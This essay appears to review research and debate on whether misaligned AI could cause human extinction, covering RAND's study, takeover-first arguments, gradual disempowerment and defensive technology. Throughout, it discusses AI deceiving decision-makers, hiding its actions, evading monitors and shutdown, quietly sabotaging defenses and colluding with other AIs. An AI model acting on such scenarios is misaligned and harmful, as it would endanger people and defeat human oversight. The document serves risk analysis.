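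Nuclear explosions alone would not be enough to kill everyone. If 12,000 warheads had to cover all the land on Earth, each would have to destroy about 12,500 square kilometers, an area larger than Jamaica. There are also too few warheads for radiation to make all usable farmland unsafe. Smoke from burning cities could do more damage by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, but Vermeer says that even a war planned to make as much smoke as possible would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

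That comparison is only partly reassuring, since a smaller disaster than the one that killed the dinosaurs might still cause human extinction. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, who took the risk of mass famine seriously, also judged that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly.

RAND considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could give AI a role in the decision, AI could deceive the people who decide, or AI could gain control of weapons without permission. RAND took the second and third seriously as risks of war, but could not find a "plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

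The finding depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the possible effects of very rapid technological progress, agrees that a catastrophic nuclear winter seems unlikely even after a full-scale war with existing weapons, but argues that it would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. The destructive power of the world's explosives has grown that much before, rising ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

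### Disease and the number of survivors

The team was less sure about disease. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat," but the report is more cautious. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the team says it could not determine whether disease is a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility."

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. One person in 10,000 would survive, and the world has about 8.2 billion people:

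8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this disease would leave roughly two hundred times as many survivors as needed. To leave only 4,000 people alive, it would have to kill 99.99995 percent of the population, sparing about one person in two million.

The calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. If 1 percent of people never did, 82 million would live even if it killed everyone it infected. Past a certain point, making the disease deadlier makes hardly any difference unless it also reaches more people. Similarly, the RAND team thought that someone could probably design an attack with close to 100 percent lethality, and that the main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to reach those communities in some other way.

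However, 820,000 survivors might struggle to recover if they were scattered evenly. A town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never find anyone else. A few thousand people living together on an island, with tools and food, would have better prospects. The figure of a few thousand is therefore a reasonable guide to how many people a recovery needs, but only if they can find each other and live off what is around them.

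The RAND report also warns that the danger of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived for the species to recover, because a small population without a functioning society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. It adds that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. These points weaken the case that humanity would survive, but they don't refute it. People lived through natural disasters in small groups for most of the species' history, and an AI that planned several attacks would have to carry out all of them.

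### Heating the planet on purpose

RAND concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that were still habitable, as far as the poles if necessary.

The team found that, of the three routes, only gases that warm the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide clearly met the standard of no survivors. Industry can make these gases in large quantities, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a total smaller than the mass of plastic people produce every year would heat the Earth until no part of it was habitable. Even a remote village that isolation would protect from a disease could not escape the heat. The report calls this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis."

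The authors wrote "potential" because they had shown that the planet could become uninhabitable, not that an AI could make it so. They say it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect." An AI would have to organize chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, for no commercial purpose, without international monitors noticing. It would also have to hide the effect on global temperature, which seems hard to do. If governments noticed in time and still controlled the factories, they could close them.

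Of the three routes, heating the planet has the firmest physical basis and the least to do with AI. A human government could in principle do the same thing. An AI might be more willing to, since any people who heated the planet this much would die as well.

### Four things an AI would need

From the three cases, the team drew up four requirements and concluded that an AI without all of them would fail.

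1. An objective to cause human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to stay hidden for long enough.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

The first requirement, an intent to cause extinction, follows from how hard the task is. In all three cases, RAND found extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome." Killing everyone takes a long series of steps, including a search for the last survivors, and nobody would complete them all by accident. An AI could have this intent without hating people, if everyone's death were a step toward another of its goals. Many misaligned AIs would not have this intent, however.

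To meet the second requirement, an AI must be able to carry out a plan as well as know how. For the biological route, the report says it would need either human assistance or widely capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, thinks the report relies too heavily on robots here, because an AI could hire or otherwise convince people. The difficulty would then lie in the third requirement, where the evidence is mixed. AI systems can change opinions and deceive strangers, but nobody has shown that one could recruit people for a long and dangerous project.

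The fourth requirement matters because power plants and data centers need people to run them. If enough people died, these facilities would shut down and the AI would stop running, probably before it had found the last survivors. In the published stories that end in extinction, too, the last people die only after machines can replace human workers.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. Today's systems are much further from meeting some of them than others. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeated the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s judgment that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. It said they would have to get better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities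 fall under RAND's second and third requirements, and AI systems are improving at several. The list leaves out running the world's power grids and chip factories without workers, because an AI could take control of society long before it could do that.

Vermeer's later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), describes the first requirement more loosely. It assumes an AI whose goals "lead it to threaten human beings on a large scale", and cites the extinction report for this description. This is closer to what most researchers who worry about misalignment have in mind, since a goal that is not about people can still lead an AI to threaten them. However, the later paper is about stopping a catastrophe, and a goal can lead to a catastrophe without leading to extinction.

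### The reply: control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply about a month after the report, objecting that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It argues that RAND's researchers tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves, then treated the flaws in those plans as evidence of safety.

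Its main argument is that an AI could seize power first and cause extinction later. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, but people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, to surrender. That is about one death for every 7,800 people. The same ratio today would mean about a million deaths worldwide, compared with the 8.2 billion that extinction requires. Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan."

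The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force if it could shape what people believe or pay them to do what it wanted. It concedes that this is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle it. It approves of parts of the report, such as the focus on what an AI could do instead of what it would want. It also finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article about it.

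The Dutch example supports part of the argument. The Germans murdered about 100,000 of the country's Jews during the occupation, which is evidence that control makes mass killing easier. But the Germans already had an army in the Netherlands when the Dutch forces surrendered. An AI would need something comparable, and the example doesn't show how it would get it. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still free to fight. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to leave no such countries or be strong enough to hold them off.

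A reader of the reply raised two further objections. The first was that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, so critics who think RAND missed an easier route should name one. The second was that RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction, so bringing in loss of control changed the subject. The answer to the second objection was that control makes killing easier. A ruler can order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext, and an AI that could not lose power would have billions of years to do it.

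This is a good answer about time. RAND's hypothesis was about whether any extinction scenario exists, and one in which an AI first gains control and then kills people still counts. But neither control nor billions of years would give the AI a motive to kill people.

### Could people take control back?

RAND has since studied what governments could do about an AI that was already out of control. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise they ran four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

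In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human direction. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

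Many players said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to close down networks. Guessing wrong in the first week could therefore make the crisis much worse. The players also doubted that the United States could shut down the machines at risk, or even that anyone knew which ones they were.

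The exercise is relevant to the Observatory's argument because it covers the period after an AI has gained a foothold and before it has won. It suggests that a government might waste that period. It can't show that an AI could get that far, because Smith and colleagues wrote the worldwide spread into the story, and the players' pessimism was a response to that spread. No one had to work out how the AI would kill the population, either.

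Vermeer came to a similar view in November 2025 after considering three drastic ways to fight an AI that had already spread across the world. The paper concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most. It doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which might work while an AI is still running in only a few places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers still don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

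### Which of RAND's findings survive?

The complaint that RAND examined only three routes weakens its conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not its conclusion that extinction is possible. One route is enough to show possibility, and the team found that deliberate heating is a physically possible one. Three examples can't show that extinction would be very hard, because that requires ruling out every easier route, including those that use technologies nobody has foreseen. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that little can be concluded about the total risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

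The nuclear finding is convincing for a war fought with today's arsenals. It is much less informative about an AI that controlled industry for decades, because such an AI could build far more nuclear weapons.

The estimate of survivors holds for a single attack on a world that people still run. They could close borders, retreat to islands and work on a response, and the AI would get only one chance to surprise them. If the AI had already taken control, the 820,000 survivors would have nowhere safe to rebuild, and it could attack again. Vermeer's conclusion that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone therefore applies mainly to an AI that starts without power.

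The heating route becomes easier after a takeover. RAND's main doubt was that an AI would have to hide a huge industrial project from human observers, and an AI that governed those observers would not need to hide it. A takeover also weakens the claim that extinction must be intentional. The report argues that nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally because the work would require concealment. An AI that didn't need to conceal its work might ruin the climate as a by-product of something else.

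The last of the four requirements holds up best, because however an AI gained power, it could not outlive humanity unless machines could do all the work that keeps it running. An AI in control could have people build those machines, but that would take time, and people would have to keep cooperating. To win control, an AI would still need the ability to deceive and persuade people, though it would need this less afterwards.

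The Observatory's reply therefore moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, when the AI must first take control of the world. An AI that already ruled the world would have time, industry and repeated chances to kill everyone, so RAND's reasons for expecting survivors would be much weaker. RAND did not examine how likely an AI is to reach that position, and the reply offers a historical analogy but no evidence about AI.

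In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against halting AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe." The RAND study can't support this judgment about which risks are worth taking, because it never estimated the risk. The article also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful warming gases, better monitoring for outbreaks, and research on AI safety. The first three would make an attack harder for an AI that still had to fight or deceive governments, but would help little if governments had already put the AI in charge.

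## Could people die out without an attack?

In some published scenarios, nobody attacks humanity. People lose their jobs, then their influence, and finally the land and energy they need to live, which machines can use more profitably. A convincing scenario of this kind would be a counterexample to RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional.

### Robots that work and vote

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, AI models handle business correspondence in many industries by 2026, and customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They listen patiently and keep secrets, so many people come to see them as friends, and by 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether the robots are sentient. More and more jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as people. Politicians practically promise to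 approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. Some countries later let AI systems hold office.

In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all work of economic value, and because they also spend money, industry increasingly serves them. Humans become a minority of both customers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines pays better than growing crops. Within a few years after farming ends as an industry, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

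Nobody in the story plans to kill everyone, but when people try to regain control by force, machines kill them "as pests."

The most important step in the story is that robots gain the legal right to own property and vote. Without those rights, their earnings would go to people, and only people could vote. Some countries might grant robots these rights out of sympathy, but the story requires most of the world to do so. The famine is also hard to explain. Hungry people with money would bid up the price of food until farming became profitable again, so almost everyone must have lost their income, and nobody with money must be willing to feed them. The robots in the story pledge their earnings to charity, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of that money buys food.

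They leave out extinction from people having too few children, because it is less abrupt and therefore less urgent. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would take 21 generations, or about 600 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to about 4,000. For humanity to die out, the decline would also have to continue in every community, including those that now have large families.

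### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano's earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two kinds of failure, a "whimper" and a "bang." It rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

The whimper scenario happens because AI is better at goals that are easy to measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. As AI gets better at hitting such targets, hitting them stops giving people what they wanted. Police might suppress complaints, for example, and advisers might manipulate investors into thinking their money has had an effect. People get richer for a while, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually, human intentions have little effect on society's direction.

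In the version Christiano describes, nobody has to die. Humanity spreads through the stars, but its present values are only one of many influences on what happens, and a weak one.

The bang is a takeover by AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce these by accident, because performing well in training is a good way for such a system to gain influence. The systems are useful and seem harmless for a long time, while society comes to depend on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems stop cooperating. The takeover could also be bloodless. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that the machines ignore it. Christiano doesn't say that the takeover kills everyone.

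### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the slow version into a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people, and that this dependence will fade as AI replaces human labor. They also argue that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

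Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want. Once machines do the work, people lose both their pay and their part in business decisions. Culture has had a similar constraint, because a group whose beliefs made its members unproductive or got them killed would lose out to other groups. If AI systems produce most of the culture and do most of the work, ideas that harm people could spread without holding back the groups that adopt them.

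David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, explained the political part to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people made those states richer and stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state that got its income and its soldiers from machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

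Competition drives all of this. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a company that wants to keep people in charge of some decisions may lose business to rivals that don't. Humans decide so much more slowly than machines that keeping them involved would severely limit growth. The pressure could start before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency but the AI distorts the values in their work, important work could drift away from what people care about while humans still do part of it.

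The usual real-world comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people because they don't need their people's labor, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are richer than most countries. Saudis have little say in how their country is run, yet the state spends heavily on them. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would go hungry.

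### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes." They reason that the loss of power would be worldwide and permanent, and that human flourishing takes substantial resources. A permanent loss leaves unlimited time for something to go wrong. The point about resources is weaker, because people can survive on far less than they need to flourish.

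Duvenaud described to Wiblin how the last step might happen. At first, and perhaps for a long time, life gets better for most people because nearly all goods and services become cheap. But the machine economy keeps doubling until something basic, such as land or power, becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family's income rises tenfold while the rent on its acre of land rises a thousandfold. The family can buy ten times as much of most things but can no longer afford the acre.

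A family that owned its acre could stay, unless the state taxed the land heavily or took it. Duvenaud expects pressure on the state to do one or the other. The government might come to see it as "criminally decadent" for a few people to use an acre's worth of sunlight when the same energy could run millions of virtual minds. A state that acted on this view would know that people were losing what they lived on, so the deaths would not be entirely accidental, even if nobody wanted them.

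He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever, and that keeping them alive might be very cheap. The English aristocracy, his main historical example, owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. Kings lost nearly all their power and became figureheads. Both groups lost influence, but neither died out.

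Other writers mostly assert this step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive long once AIs controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. This would happen only if no one supported them. Growiec and Prettner allow for extinction long after a takeover, either by chance or because a misaligned AI learns something new or gains a new ability. They assume that this could happen and calculate how much society should pay to avoid it, so their model isn't evidence that it would happen.

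*Levels of Doom* argues that even if AI systems cared about people just enough to keep them alive, as Christiano thinks they might, most of the case for expecting AI to disempower people would still hold.

### Would ownership, votes or honest advice protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* in detail. It argues that people will own the machines, so they will receive the profits even if they earn no wages. It adds that if AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and give the revenue to people. When Wiblin made a similar point, Duvenaud replied that formal ownership may not mean much if the owners produce nothing, decide nothing and don't understand the economy they own.

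According to the notes, wealth and power are likely to become far more concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be extinction, because the owners would still be alive. Anyone who predicts extinction by this route has to explain how even the people who own the AI companies and run the most powerful states would lose everything.

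People could also use their votes to resist disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that humans will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute wealth. Duvenaud thinks competition between countries would leave politicians with few real choices, whatever they promised. He noted that no one ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Wiblin saw a tension, since people without jobs would have more time for politics than ever. Duvenaud answered that this is why governments would crack down. If 30 or 40 percent of people could protest full-time, the state might have to restrict their freedom to survive, and it would no longer need their labor. This is a plausible route to dictatorship rather than extinction, since a dictatorship has human rulers.

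The critical notes also raise the question of why those rulers would let themselves lose power. If developers had solved alignment, leaders could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where events were heading. Only a few dozen people would need to cooperate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make that easier. The notes offer a guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

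They then try to make the most convincing version of the opposite case. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell advanced AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them. People who use misaligned AI freely get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the idea that an AI's own projects are a good use of resources. More careful people start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version is more believable because it doesn't require leaders to ignore advice they trust, but it still doesn't explain why people would die.

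### Would people let it happen?

A slow decline gives people time to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the gradual scenarios for leaving this out. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each problem makes the others worse, but nothing counteracts them. Jedlička thinks it much more likely that people would organize, form coalitions and fight over AI, perhaps before it could replace them. Such conflict could stop the decline or change its direction, but it could also do great damage. Jedlička's criticism therefore gives more reason to doubt the predicted course of events than to expect a good outcome.

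In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes populist movements for reform, but they are poorly directed, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues add that states could use AI to influence culture and behavior, which would make it harder for people to organize resistance.

People might also lose the skills they would need to take work back from machines. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding about doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to help them look for growths in the bowel. When they stopped using it, they found 21 percent fewer than before. In the paper's mathematical model, human skill can collapse suddenly once AI passes a certain level of ability, and recovery is extremely slow. If the model is right, people could have less warning than the word "gradual" implies. But in the same model, doing 20 percent of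 tasks without AI preserves most human ability, so the problem has a fairly easy remedy if people adopt it in time.

### How the slow pathways differ from the sudden ones

The slow pathways require many AI systems that do nearly every job, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, but not a single AI that can outwit all of humanity. These systems don't risk killing workers they still need, because people lose their influence only after machines can replace them.

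Extinction without an attack also requires much less secrecy. The changes in Critch and Tsimerman's story are public, legal and often popular, so a leaked memo or a suspicious laboratory worker wouldn't stop them. Christiano's "bang" scenario is an exception, because influence-seeking systems have to hide their goals until it is too late to remove the systems.

An AI also doesn't have to trick or bribe anyone into helping, because millions of people do the necessary work when they buy robots, automate their companies and vote for politicians who use AI well. So doubts that people would knowingly help with mass killing hardly apply. The main doubt is whether billions of people, including the few who own the machines, would fail to change course for years as their situation got worse.

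The two kinds of pathway can also combine. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment is partly under way before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. *AI 2027* describes roughly this sequence.

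## Could defenders with their own AI stop an attack?

In most of the scenarios, an AI becomes enormously powerful while its victims defend themselves with roughly what they have today. Vitalik Buterin challenges this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's abilities barely change. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that people with medicine that good should also be much better at protecting themselves against an artificial disease.

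Buterin accepts the story up to the attack for the sake of argument. He doesn't dispute that superintelligence could be dangerous, and he leaves aside how soon it will arrive.

### Better defenses against disease, hacking and persuasion

Against disease, Buterin proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that quickly detect infections and unknown viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warnings from tests by a factor of 3, and even simple immune treatments by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so a disease that would normally spread from each patient to 15 others would die out. The figures are rough and assume that most of the world adopts all three measures.

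Buterin admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that these measures wouldn't stop other weapons, such as tiny drones. But he argues that imperfect defenses can still be useful, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might not attack if there were a high chance of partial failure. This argument is good for an AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which is secure when it attacks, but weaker for U3 in Clymer's story, which attacks because its rivals are catching up.

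Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He argues that an AI that finds software flaws helps attackers if only they have it, but once such AIs are widely available, software makers can use them to remove flaws before releasing a program. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

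To protect people from manipulation, Buterin wants them to have a loyal AI on their own devices. A superhumanly persuasive AI would then have to persuade someone advised by an AI only slightly less capable than itself. Most people might not get such an adviser in time, but Buterin thinks it would help a great deal if politicians, officials and key programmers had one.

These defenses would work only under three conditions:

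- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control are in charge of physical security.
- The AI can't hack and disable everyone's defenses at once.
- The AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years.

### What if nobody can make an AI loyal?

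Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), an online discussion that several other researchers joined. His main objection is that in the ending where everyone dies, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI adviser would be misaligned too. He adds that a small company might learn to build a trustworthy AI in 2028, but it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might already be obstructing the company.

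He also thinks a world could cure aging and still be unable to defend itself. He imagines that by then the leading companies will have absorbed or defeated their competitors, so misaligned AIs will develop nearly all the new technology. Abram Demski, another participant, added that these AIs could fail to develop any defense that would stop them, or produce a poor version.

This is a serious problem for Buterin's defense against manipulation, because a disloyal adviser could be worse than none. It is less serious for some of the other defenses, such as air filters, which have no goals and could be installed now, before any AI is capable enough to sabotage the work. The dispute is then partly about whether people would prepare in time, which Yudkowsky doubted. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and noted that even COVID-19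 had not led to massive investment in fast defenses.

People might also notice if an AI held back useful defenses. Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that threatened its plans. Some employees would conclude that it was hostile, but others would think it had different priorities. The test would be worth doing because it might catch clumsy sabotage, but Davidson agreed that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort.

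### How far ahead is the leading AI?

Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. He also expects a real conflict to be messier than the swift attack in *AI 2027*, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words.

But he thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need an AI that was actually aligned, and he expects aligning it to set a company back more than three months.

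Davidson thought a six-month gap would matter less, because it takes years to build new physical infrastructure. They may both be right, since a six-month lead allows much more progress in thinking than in building factories. An AI that thinks at fifty times human speed does 25 years of thinking in six months, but physical steps in construction, such as waiting for concrete to set, still take as long as before.

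In early 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with a closer race than *AI 2027*. Two American companies start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario ends with humanity keeping the Earth while misaligned AIs take the stars. That would be a huge loss, but humanity would survive. A story can't show that competition would prevent extinction, but this one does show how much the outcome of *AI 2027* depends on assuming a single American leader.

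Defenders would also need military strength. Kokotajlo gave the example of France, which might protect its power grid from hacking but still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden suggested that governments could have different companies supply the AI for different military units, so that no single system controlled an entire army. But Finnveden warned that the AIs might all be misaligned and join forces.

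### Would rival AIs side with people?

Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to be able and motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would make a deal with each other instead of with people. An AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people could reward it with property or rights that courts would protect. The other AIs would be breaking the law and lying to seize power, so their promises would be less credible than people's.

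Finnveden thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce such a deal, so a superintelligence would break it once it no longer needed people. Davidson still thought a few people could make a credible offer, but accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not.

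*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives another reason why rivalry might help. It argues that a misaligned AI with vastly more power than humanity would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In one case it considers, the AI competes with rivals for what people produce, so it has a reason to keep people productive. That reason disappears once machines can produce the same things more cheaply.

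*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would probably train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might share the same faults.

### Does attack or defense improve faster?

The same AI can help both attackers and defenders. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, helps the people who repair them and those who exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. If so, Buterin's defenses would start at a disadvantage in biology.

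*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that defensive technology won't be enough, because some future attacks may be cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually prevail, attackers may have the advantage at first, because AI systems could attack vital infrastructure before defenders have secured all of it.

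Buterin's own account of hacking includes a period before defenders catch up with attackers. How dangerous that period would be depends on what an AI could do during it. Killing everyone would probably take longer, and RAND's researchers expected extinction threats to unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Taking control of a government or an army might be much quicker, and an AI that had done so could prevent the defenders from ever catching up.

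Buterin wants to make societies harder to harm, so that they rely less on one dominant power to find every threat. He calls this choosing to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers this kind of protection where it is feasible, but it isn't always feasible. Societies can't give everyone body armor, for example, so they deal with murder mainly by catching murderers. He thinks it is essential that the most powerful AIs are aligned.

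Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that more time would help. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026). According to a video by Rodriguez and Cox, his team's *AI 2040* plan would use the delay to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. The second aim is close to what Buterin had asked for.

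### Laboratories, factories and institutions

However clever an AI is, it may still have to wait for experiments, buildings and permits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to limit the danger of testing them on real roads.

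Organizations also tend to try machines on minor jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of something important. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside the AI.

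The *AI 2027* team replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. The team also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how widely people use AI now. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

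The AI Futures Project has a better argument about whose adoption of AI matters. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armies, and AI companies can use their own systems immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their evidence about slow adoption doesn't cover one of the most important steps in *AI 2027*, when armies give weapons to an AI.

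The paperclip example also depends on the robot revealing its faults in early tests. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine an AI's internal workings. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AIs are close to human ability, but expects them only to buy time. It compares a superintelligence to a top intelligence service, which ordinary security measures won't keep out.

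Kapoor and Narayanan clarified their argument about delay after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly but was more worried about its dangers. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the danger from misuse depends on the balance of attack and defense, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A misaligned AI attacking on its own would not need to go through that process either.

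Slow institutions could therefore make an attack more dangerous. Schools, hospitals and power companies have to pay for better defenses, install them and learn to use them, while an attacker doesn't have to do any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in such defenses and call the American government's record so far "underwhelming."

Delay is a bigger obstacle to an AI whose goal is to survive without people, because building machines to replace them takes time however fast the AI thinks. The objection is therefore strongest against the rapid growth of the robot economy in *AI 2027*.

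### The objection after a year of rapid progress

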